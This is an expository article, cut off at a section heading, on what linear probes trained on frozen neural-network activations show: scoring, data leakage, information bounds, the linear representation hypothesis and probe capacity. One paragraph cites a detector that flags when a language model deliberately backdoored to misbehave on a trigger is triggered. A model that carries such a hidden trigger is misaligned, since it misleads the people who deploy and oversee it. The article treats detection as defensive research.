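# Linear probes on frozen neural networks: what a successful probe shows about the network

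## What is a linear probe?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a variable, called the target, from the activations of a neural network, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. The target may be a label, such as a word's part of speech, or a quantity, such as the speed of a ball in a video. If the probe predicts the target well on data it was not trained on, the target is linearly decodable from those activations. Researchers have probed networks for text, photographs, video, robot control and physical simulation. Probes take little compute to train, and they help researchers study activations that people cannot interpret by looking at them.

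Those numbers come from layers. In the simplest case, a layer takes a vector from the previous layer, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which differ from input to input. The vector $h_\ell(x)$ contains the activations of layer $\ell$ for input $x$ and has from a few dozen to a few million entries.

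Freezing the network means keeping its weights fixed throughout the study. If training the probe also changed those weights, the activations would shift to suit the probe's task, and the score would apply to a different network from the one under study. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. Like a thermometer, a probe must not change what it measures, so only the probe's own parameters are trained.

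### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video network's activations carry the speed of a ball. The researcher collects videos in which the speed is known (simulated ones are convenient because the simulator supplies the exact value), runs each through the frozen network, and stores one layer's activations with the speed. This gives a matrix $H$, with one row per example and one column per activation, and a list $y$ of speeds. Fitting the probe is then ordinary statistics and doesn't involve the network. The researcher fits a linear map from $H$ to $y$ on some of the rows, scores it on the held-out rows, and repeats this for every layer to plot score against depth. Storing the activations saves time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through one network, but could read saved activations for 6,000 images a second from disk.

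For a numerical target the probe is $\hat{y} = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ holds one weight per activation and $b$ is a constant. Ridge regression, a common way to fit it, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error over the $N$ training examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and adding such a penalty is what statisticians call regularisation. Once the researcher has subtracted the column means from $H$ and the mean from $y$, the best weights follow from a single formula:

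$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y .$$

The penalty matters most when there are more activations than examples. Plain least squares can then usually fit every training point exactly, including the noise, using large weights that happen to cancel, and those weights predict poorly on new data. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller but makes the probe fit the training data less closely. Researchers normally choose its value on a separate validation set. Some use no penalty. For example, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) set $\lambda$ to zero in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* when they probed a robot-control network for the positions of the robot's wrist and of the object it was handling.

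For a target with $K$ classes the usual choice is a logistic probe, which outputs a probability for each class:

$$p_k(h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)} .$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p_{y_i}(h_i)$, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct class. With two classes, the probability of "yes" reduces to $1/(1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)})$, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a plane in the space of activations. Classes that such planes can divide are called linearly separable. Both fitting problems are convex, meaning that all minima are equally low, so a poor score cannot come from an unlucky starting point. Probes with hidden layers lack that guarantee, which Alain and Bengio gave as a reason to hold off on using them.

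### Accuracy, R² and correlation

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of blind guessing. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to sort sentences into eight length bands, and always choosing the most common band was right 20.1% of the time. An accuracy of 45% is a clear success on that task, but it would be below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no task.

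For numerical targets the standard score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

which compares the probe's squared error with that of a constant guess at the mean, $\bar{y}$. A perfect probe gets 1 and the constant guess gets 0. Nothing stops the score from going below zero, since a probe can easily do worse than the mean on data unlike its training data. Ruiz and colleagues met this so often when they moved probes to altered scenes that they cut their charts off at −1.

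Some studies report the Pearson correlation $r$ instead. It measures how closely predictions and true values follow some straight line, so it ignores errors of scale and offset. If the true speeds are 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and the predictions are 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is −149. The best possible rescaling and shift of the predictions gives $R^2 = r^2$, so the unadjusted predictions have $R^2 \le r^2$ whenever the correlation is positive.

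A high correlation can make a probe look more accurate than it is. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, probed a network trained on planetary orbits for gravitational force and reported a correlation of 0.91. The square of that is 0.83, so the probe explained at most 83% of the variance in the force, and possibly much less. Its predictions were off by 24.5% on average. A linear probe on the raw orbital data had a correlation of 0.45, which caps its $R^2$ at 0.20, so the gap between the two probes is large by either measure.

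### Pooling and splitting the data

A linear probe needs one vector per example, and most networks produce many. A language model has a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and an image network has one for every patch of the picture. Pooling combines them, most often by taking the average. For tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ the pooled vector is

$$v = \frac{\sum_j m_j t_j}{\sum_j m_j},$$

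where $m_j$ is 0 for padding tokens that only fill out the sequence and 1 for the rest.

Pooling also keeps probes to a manageable size. One of the early layers that Alain and Bengio probed has 28 × 28 positions with 256 numbers each, or about 200,000 activations. With 1,000 classes to predict, an unpooled probe would need about 200 million weights, while a probe on the averaged activations needs 256,000. But averaging discards information about location, except for what the vectors themselves encode about their position, so a probe for an object's position can fail after pooling even if the layer encoded that position. Ruiz and colleagues therefore averaged each camera's patches separately at the network's vision stage and joined the results end to end.

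For some targets, summing over positions matches the physics. To predict the total internal energy of a simulated gas, Internò and colleagues applied the same small linear map at every grid cell and summed the outputs. Because the map is linear, this is equivalent to summing the activations first and applying the map once.

Held-out data are a fair test of a probe only if they are really new, which is easy to get wrong with video. At 30 frames a second, frame 101 of a clip is almost a copy of frame 100. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict speed from 100 clips of 300 frames, each showing a ball that rolls at its own constant speed in front of its own background. If the researcher shuffles all 30,000 frames and holds back a fifth of them at random, nearly every test frame has a near-copy in the training set. A probe with a few hundred weights can then score close to perfectly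 by matching backgrounds to speeds, with no information about motion. If the researcher holds back 20 whole clips instead, matching backgrounds no longer helps, because the new backgrounds carry no information about speed. The data set is also smaller than it looks, because its 30,000 rows contain only 100 independent speeds.

The same is true of successive positions along an orbit or successive moments of a robot's task, and the remedy is to split the data by whole video or trajectory. Ruiz and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and they kept each episode within a single fifth.

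The choice of layer can leak test data in a subtler way. If a researcher scores every layer on the test set and reports the best one, the reported score comes out slightly too high. Internò and colleagues chose the layer for their 0.91 result by comparing layers on the same 50 test sets that produced that result. The bias is probably slight when there are few layers to choose from, but choosing the layer on a separate validation set would have removed it.

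### Where the method came from

Before anyone probed deep networks, neuroscientists trained linear classifiers on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, or on human brain scans, to predict what the subject was looking at. They found that objects become easier to separate linearly at later stages of the visual pathway.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces its use in language research to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both studies trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. They aimed to evaluate the embeddings in more detail than performance on a larger task would allow.

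Alain and Bengio applied the idea to every layer of image networks. They probed ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, for those same categories. The probe's error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, and the fall was almost perfectly steady. Deeper layers in this network also have more channels, which gave the deeper probes more numbers to work with. This difference can't explain the whole trend, because the error still fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six successive blocks with the same number of channels.

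Probe accuracy can rise with depth because later layers put information about the category into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. Each layer computes its output from its input alone, so later layers hold no more information about the category than the pixels do, and usually less. In the notation of information theory, if $X \to Y \to Z$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The final layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the layer just beneath it towards linear separability, and earlier layers acquire some of the same property as a by-product. Later work defined "usable information" as the information that a limited predictor can extract.

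Two smaller experiments in the same paper are still useful. In one, the researchers put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probe error still fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, so falling error does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. In the other, they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that the first half contributed nothing, which the training loss alone would not have shown.

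Over the next two years the method became a standard tool in language research. Adi and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors encode a sentence's length, words and word order, but their classifiers had a hidden layer and so were not linear probes. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) assembled ten such tasks and applied them to three sentence encoders trained in eight different ways. They objected that the usual benchmark tasks were too complex for anyone to tell which information in the vector had produced the score.

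In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used linear probes to study how a small network calculated the answers to expressions such as "( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) )", reading one symbol at a time. One possible method is to finish each bracket separately and store the partial results. Another is to keep a single running total. The two methods require different intermediate values after each symbol, so the researchers trained probes to predict both sequences from the network's activations. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, predictions of the running total had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. The researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total method. They chose linear probes so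 that the probes would read out values already present and not do the arithmetic themselves.

### Two uses of a score

By 2018, some researchers were using this procedure to find out how useful a set of features is for a task, while others were using it to find out what a network represents, or even how it works. Belinkov observes that papers of the period switched between terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability", often without defining them.

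For the first purpose, the probe's score is enough. Safety monitoring is a current example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a linear detector for a language model deliberately trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt, the detector ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Whoever runs that detector needs it to keep working on new prompts, but doesn't need to know whether the model itself uses the direction the detector found.

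For the second purpose, the score is only evidence, because it could have other explanations. Belinkov writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the network, the data that trained the network and the data that trained the probe. A claim that the network represents speed therefore attributes to the network alone a result that depends on all four. Control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels to learn, are one way to measure how much the probe contributed. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that even with the probe ruled out as the explanation, a high $R^2$ is consistent with two kinds of network. The network may have the variable as an axis of its activations, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, or it may only have features varied enough for a linear map to construct the variable from them.

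A probe can score well above chance on a property that the vector does not store, as a word-order test by Adi and colleagues shows. One of their sentence vectors was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which stays the same when the words are reordered. Given this average and the vectors of two words from the sentence, a classifier still picked the word that came first about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the sentence vector, accuracy dropped by about three points. The classifier had learned which English words tend to come before others, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence. The 70% correctly measured what the classifier could do with ordinary English, but it did not show that the averaged vector stores word order.

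## What does it mean for activations to encode a variable?

When a linear probe recovers a ball's speed from a layer of a video network, a researcher may report that the layer "encodes" speed. This could mean that the activations contain information about speed, that a linear map can extract that information, or that the network uses it to produce its output. The second and third claims each imply the first, but they don't imply each other. A probe may perfectly recover a variable that the network doesn't use, and the network may use a variable stored in a form that no linear probe can read.

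### Why presence says so little

Information theory measures presence by mutual information, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a variable $Y$, in bits, is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

and it measures how uncertain someone is about $Y$ before seeing any evidence. For a ball with four equally likely speeds it is 2 bits. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations $h$. Mutual information is the difference:

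$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

If the activations reveal only whether the ball has one of the two faster speeds, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit.

A probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, because its expected cross-entropy can't be smaller than $H(Y \mid h)$. If a probe for the four speeds has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on new data, the layer holds at least 1.7 bits about speed. It may hold more, in a form that the probe can't read.

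The upper bound is the inequality that applied to Alain and Bengio's image networks, known as the data processing inequality:

$$I(Y;h) \le I(Y;x).$$

The proof takes two lines. The information that $x$ and $h$ jointly hold about $Y$ can be split in two ways:

$$I(Y;x) + I(Y;h \mid x) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;x \mid h).$$

The second term on the left is zero because $x$ determines $h$. The second term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows. If the layer is invertible, meaning that $h$ also determines $x$, the same argument works in the other direction and the inequality becomes an equality. For example, multiplying $h$ by an invertible matrix doesn't change how much information it carries about any variable.

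Language models are invertible in this sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the standard kind of language model, give different activations to different input texts. They also found no two texts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already assumed this invertibility for the language model BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, and concluded that its activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof treats activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes this difference and sketches an extension of the proof from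 activations to the model's output probabilities.

The theorem also covers untrained networks with random weights, so their activations contain every word's part of speech, the number of letters in the text, and whether that number is prime. If presence were enough for encoding, an untrained language model would encode every property that its input text determines. Presence is a more substantial claim for other networks. A video network that reduces millions of pixel values to a few thousand activations has to discard some information, and averaging over positions discards more. Even there, presence only means that the network has not yet discarded the information.

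### Information that a limited predictor can use

Although the activations determine the text, the text can be hard to compute from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that in the language model GPT-2, each set of activations comes from exactly one text, and the difficulty is in finding that text efficiently. Mutual information doesn't measure this difficulty because its definition puts no limit on the computing power used to recover the text.

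Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a restricted one. They start from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the values of $Y$. It can also make a prediction without an input, written $f[\varnothing]$. The remaining uncertainty is the expected loss of the best allowed predictor:

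$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right].$$

Usable information is the amount by which the input reduces that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If each predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ outputs a normal distribution with variance ½, centred on a linear prediction $\hat{y}$, the quantity is $R^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The loss in that case is $(y-\hat{y})^2$ plus a constant. Apart from the constant, the best expected loss is the variance of $Y$ without an input, and the variance that the regression leaves unexplained with one. The constant cancels when we subtract,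 which leaves $R^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(Y)$. So a linear probe's $R^2$ estimates the share of a variable's variance that linear predictors can recover from the layer.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from layer to layer. Suppose a ball moves along a line with a velocity $v$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and a layer stores $v$. The ball's kinetic energy is proportional to $v^2$, so the layer determines the energy. Yet a linear probe for the energy has an $R^2$ of exactly 0, because $v$ and $-v$ give the same energy and the best straight-line fit is therefore flat. Suppose the next layer computes two activations, $\max(0, v)$ and $\max(0, -v)$. Their difference is $v$, so the two layers carry the same information. Their sum is $|v|$, which tracks $v^2$ closely, and a linear probe on the two activations has an $R^2$ of 15/16, or about 0.94.

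Xu and colleagues give decryption as an extreme case. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain text. The rising curves that Alain and Bengio measured are a milder case.

Usable information can also fall while the underlying information stays the same. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed a 24-layer speech network to find out which of 76 words a short clip contained. The linear probe's estimate of the mutual information was highest in the middle layers. They then trained all the layers above the probed one together with the probe, in effect making the probe much larger. The resulting estimates were always higher than the linear ones, which suggests that the later layers still held the information in a nonlinear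 form. A peak in linear-probe accuracy therefore marks where a variable is easiest to read, and much earlier layers may already have held the information.

### A layer that stores three positions

Linear decodability is a stronger claim than presence, but weaker than it sounds. Suppose a layer does nothing but store three activations, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the positions of a ball along a line in three successive frames.

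A probe with weights (−1, 1) on the last two positions computes $p_3 - p_2$, the ball's velocity in units per frame. One with weights (1, −2, 1) on all three computes

$$(p_3 - p_2) - (p_2 - p_1) = p_1 - 2p_2 + p_3,$$

which is the change in velocity, or the acceleration. For positions 1, 3 and 7 the two probes give a velocity of 4 and an acceleration of 2. Strictly, 4 is the average velocity between the last two frames. If the acceleration is constant, weights of (½, −2, 1½) give the velocity at the last frame itself, which is 5. With varied and noise-free training data, least squares will find these weights and both probes will have an $R^2$ of 1. If all the balls have the same mass, multiplying the acceleration weights by that mass gives an equally perfect probe for force.

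Yet the probe does the subtraction, so the layer has not computed velocity, acceleration or force. The scores are perfect because any weighted sum of variables that a layer holds linearly is linearly decodable too. A linear probe might not even need the network. If a white ball of constant size crosses a black background, its position is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, so a linear probe could read velocity from the raw frames. *Conditional probing* (2021) addresses this kind of problem by measuring the usable information that a layer adds beyond a chosen baseline.

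Noise makes the two scores differ. If each stored position has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the velocity has variance $2\sigma^2$ and the error in the acceleration has variance $6\sigma^2$, because each variance is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Acceleration may then get a lower score than velocity even though the network treats them identically.

In two dimensions, the layer stores a horizontal and a vertical position for each frame. The velocity components $v_x$ and $v_y$ can still be computed by subtraction, but speed is $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, which no linear map computes. Reversing the ball's motion leaves its speed the same but flips the sign of any linear combination of $v_x$ and $v_y$. If the balls start at random places and are equally likely to move in any direction, whatever their speed, the best linear probe for speed has an $R^2$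 of 0.

The data set can hide this. Suppose every ball moves within 30 degrees of straight right, with directions spread evenly over that range and speeds spread evenly between 1 and 3. Speed is then almost the same as $v_x$, so the best linear probe for speed has an $R^2$ of about 0.98, even though the layer is the same as when the balls move in all directions. A high score for speed is good evidence of a nonlinear computation somewhere before the probe only if the balls in the test move in all directions.

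### The linear representation hypothesis

Many studies justify linear probes by the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The term spread after Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis in this form in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found 612 papers that use the term, 447 of them from 2025, and found that these papers define the hypothesis in different ways.

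In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, every feature that a network uses is a direction. This claim can be tested, and the survey lists counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. In the weak version, some features are directions. Many experiments support the weak version, but none could refute it, because finding a feature that is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

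Park and colleagues split the hypothesis differently in 2024. They start with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". In their subspace version, the difference between the two words' activation vectors lies in the same subspace for every pair. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. In the intervention version, adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the concept's value.

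The stored positions show why measurement and intervention need separate names. The weights (0, −1, 1) read the velocity, but adding that vector to the activations raises the velocity by 2 and the acceleration by 3. To raise the velocity by 1 without changing the acceleration or the starting position, we have to add (0, 1, 2), which points in a different direction. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors unifies their versions. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof applies only to a language model's last layer, where the model multiplies its activations by one vector per word to get its output. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

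How researchers define the feature matters as much as which layer they probe. One of the survey's examples is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified each stone as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes that classified each stone as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, so the two labels differ only in format.

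Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. They propose to test it for one network, one layer $\ell$, one feature $y$ and one distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ at a time. The feature is linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{loss}\left(W h_\ell(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon,$$

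where the researcher fixes the loss and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance. They treat use as a separate claim: an intervention on the representation must change the output in the corresponding way.

This definition makes the hypothesis testable, and adopting it earlier would have prevented some confusion. But the formula defines linear decodability up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The layer of stored positions satisfies it for velocity and acceleration with $\varepsilon = 0$. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that the variable is an axis of the network's activations.

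### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a version of this dispute before machine-learning researchers did. Many have concluded that a brain region represents whatever a linear classifier can predict from its activity. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) named this inference the decoder's dictum, the principle that if researchers can decode some information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a stronger assumption behind some work on artificial networks, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

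Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the argument for the dictum before rejecting it. If a brain region represents something, other regions must be able to decode it. A neuron that receives signals from a region can form a weighted sum of them in one step, which is roughly what a linear classifier does. On this argument, the classifier is a proxy for the rest of the brain, so the brain can also decode any information that the classifier can.

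They object that a linear classifier will exploit any difference between the conditions, including differences that the brain never uses. Most cells in V5/MT+, a human visual area that specialises in motion, respond to the direction of movement. In the primary visual cortex, V1, fewer than half do. Yet in one brain-scanning study that they cite, a classifier decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A plausible explanation is a slight bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which shows up in the scans but has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. The example also shows that trusting only the region with the highest score would not repair the dictum.

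Another fix is to require that the decoded information predict behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues consider this better but still insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They would prefer evidence that the arrangement of the activity predicts behaviour in detail. In some experiments, for example, people categorised an object faster when the brain activity it evoked lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard psychological model of decisions predicts.

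Only part of this criticism applies to artificial networks. A brain scanner records averages over many neurons, so a classifier can pick up patterns that no neuron receives. A probe reads the exact numbers that the network passes on. The assumption about weighted sums is also much safer, since each unit in an ordinary next layer uses the same formula as the probe, $w^\top h + b$, before applying its nonlinear function. If one unit receives all the activations that the probe reads, a linearly decodable variable is available to it in one step.

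But the unit's actual weights may not extract the variable. A probe's score can't show whether the next layer of a network reads a variable that it could read. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network represents the input in the same terms as the researcher. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates this with a simulation in which features from the decimal system were enough to decode numbers stored in binary. Decoding can succeed whenever there is a systematic mapping between the two schemes.

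### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property in a given task. The activations must carry information about the property, which Harding takes a successful probe to establish. The model must use that information to perform the task. It must also be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property for a particular input.

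Harding counts a model as using information about a property if its output gets worse after an intervention that makes probes for that property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Testing the intervention on one probe is not enough, because later layers might decode the property differently. Harding therefore requires it to work on every probe in a set that represents the ways the rest of the network could plausibly decode the property. Harding says that how to choose these probes is an open problem.

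The criterion of use is clearly needed. The layer of stored positions could feed three different networks:

| Task of the network | Output | Uses velocity? | Uses acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the ball's last position | $p_3$ | No | No |
| Predict the next position, assuming constant velocity | $2p_3 - p_2$ | Yes | No |
| Predict the next position, assuming constant acceleration | $p_1 - 3p_2 + 3p_3$ | Yes | Yes |

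Probes on the layer get the same perfect scores in all three cases, but the networks respond differently to an intervention. Changing only $p_1$ alters the acceleration but not the velocity or the last position, and it affects the output of only the network that assumes constant acceleration.

However, a network can use a variable without computing it as a separate step. The formula $2p_3 - p_2$ equals $p_3 + (p_3 - p_2)$, the last position plus the velocity, but no unit in that network holds the velocity. The network still uses velocity by Harding's criterion, because removing the information would harm its predictions. If "represents velocity" is taken to mean that the network computes the velocity and then passes it on, the definition needs a further condition.

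To encode a variable, an activation must carry information about it, even if intervening on the activation changes the output. Suppose a fourth unit's activation is 0 for every real input, and the network adds it to the predicted position. A researcher can set the activation by hand and shift the prediction just as a change in velocity would. But the unit carries no information about velocity, because its activation never varies unless someone intervenes.

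The possibility of misrepresentation is harder to assess. One reason to include it is that representations can be wrong, while information, in some uses of the word, can't be. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. Harding avoids the conflict by assigning information to the activations over the whole range of inputs, so the activations for one input can still mislead. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, and see whether the judgement improves.

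Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects Harding's third criterion, which rests on the idea that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto. A driver who systematically misreads an accurate map will get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else, so success and failure depend on both the map and how the driver uses it. Yetman's own conditions are that a state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

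This is a good argument against blaming every failure on a false representation, but it doesn't refute the criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The accurate map meets it, since the map could have had a street in the wrong place. The bigger problem is that almost any state that carries information and affects the output also meets it. If the layer stores positions 1, 4 and 7 when the ball was really at 1, 3 and 7, a network that extrapolates at constant velocity predicts a next position of 10. Correcting the stored 4 to 3 gives 11, which is closer to the 13 that the ball reaches under constant acceleration. Because so many states meet the criterion, it rarely changes the conclusion about whether a network represents a variable. It is more useful for finding out why a network made a particular mistake.

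Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other, and Yetman expects an internal representation to be equally general. By this standard, the activations that carry a ball's speed in a video network should affect the network's predictions about collisions and falling balls, as well as about the kind of clip the researcher first tested.

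## Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe's own training can raise its score, because the probe may memorise its training examples or learn from their labels a rule that also works on new examples. Even a linear probe can memorise a lot, since it has one weight for each activation and a modern network produces thousands of activations per example. Researchers nevertheless often choose linear probes because they believe these probes are too simple to memorise the examples or learn such a rule.

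### How many labels can a linear probe fit?

Suppose a researcher gives each of $N$ activation vectors one of two labels at random. There are $2^N$ ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a new proof of a formula for how many of them a linear classifier can reproduce without error. If each vector has $d$ entries, the number is

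$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Researchers now call this Cover's counting theorem. It holds for vectors in general position, meaning that any set of up to $d$ of them is linearly independent. It also assumes that the boundary passes through the origin, so for a probe with a constant $b$, $d$ is one more than the number of activations. For the four corners of a square, a probe with two weights and a constant has $d = 3$ and can produce $2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

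The proof adds one vector at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing vectors correctly can also pass through the new one, tilting it slightly gives the new vector either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new vector can take only one label. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the labellings double, and

$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

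Each layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B has $d = 4{,}096$ activations per token. When $N$ is no larger than $d$, the formula gives $2^N$, so a linear probe on such a layer can fit every possible assignment of two labels to 1,000 examples in general position. Perfect accuracy on those training examples would therefore be no evidence about the network. The same is true for any number of examples up to 4,096. Beyond that, the share of labellings that the probe can fit equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. This share is 98% at 8,000 examples, exactly half at 8,192 and 1% at 8,400. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per weight.

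Real activations can fall well short of this. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) note that general position usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and they prove that fewer labellings are then separable. If the 1,000 vectors all lay in one 50-dimensional subspace, the probe's capacity would be about 100 examples, however many activations the layer had. In practice, the vectors usually vary slightly in the remaining directions too, and a probe with no penalty on large weights can use that variation.

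Regression has the same problem. Suppose a researcher fits least squares to 1,000 examples with 768 features, and both the features and the target are random noise. The expected $R^2$ on the training data is $(p-1)/(n-1)$, where $p$ counts the features plus the constant and $n$ counts the examples (StatProofBook, *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*). Here that is 768/999, or about 0.77. The variance formula in Soch (2025), *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*, gives a standard deviation of 0.02. With 10,000 examples the expected $R^2$ falls to 0.08.

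### What held-out data catch

Testing on new examples exposes this kind of memorising. If the 768 features are independent and normally distributed, the regression's squared error on new examples averages about 4.3 times the variance of the target, an $R^2$ of about −3.3. Cover explains why a perfect fit to the training data is weak evidence that a probe will work on new examples. As long as there are no more training examples than dimensions, some of the boundaries that fit them perfectly will give a new vector one label and others the opposite label.

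Many probes can fit their training data but fail on test data. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes 1,272 probes on language models, scored by how often the right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses. Of the 591 that scored at least 95% on the training data, 165 scored at least 50% on the test data and the other 426 scored below 10%. The paper presents this as the kind of error that control tasks were designed to detect, but the test data alone were enough to detect it.

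Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't show whether the probe learned a rule from its labels, because such a rule works on new examples too. The probe that computes velocity from three stored positions gets a perfect score on any number of new clips, although it does the subtraction itself. A probe on text can use an even easier shortcut, because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. For example, "the" is a determiner in almost every sentence. If the probe can tell which word it is reading, it can learn each word's usual part of speech from the training sentences and apply it to the test sentences, which mostly contain the same words. Its accuracy could be high even if the layer stored only the word's identity.

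### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

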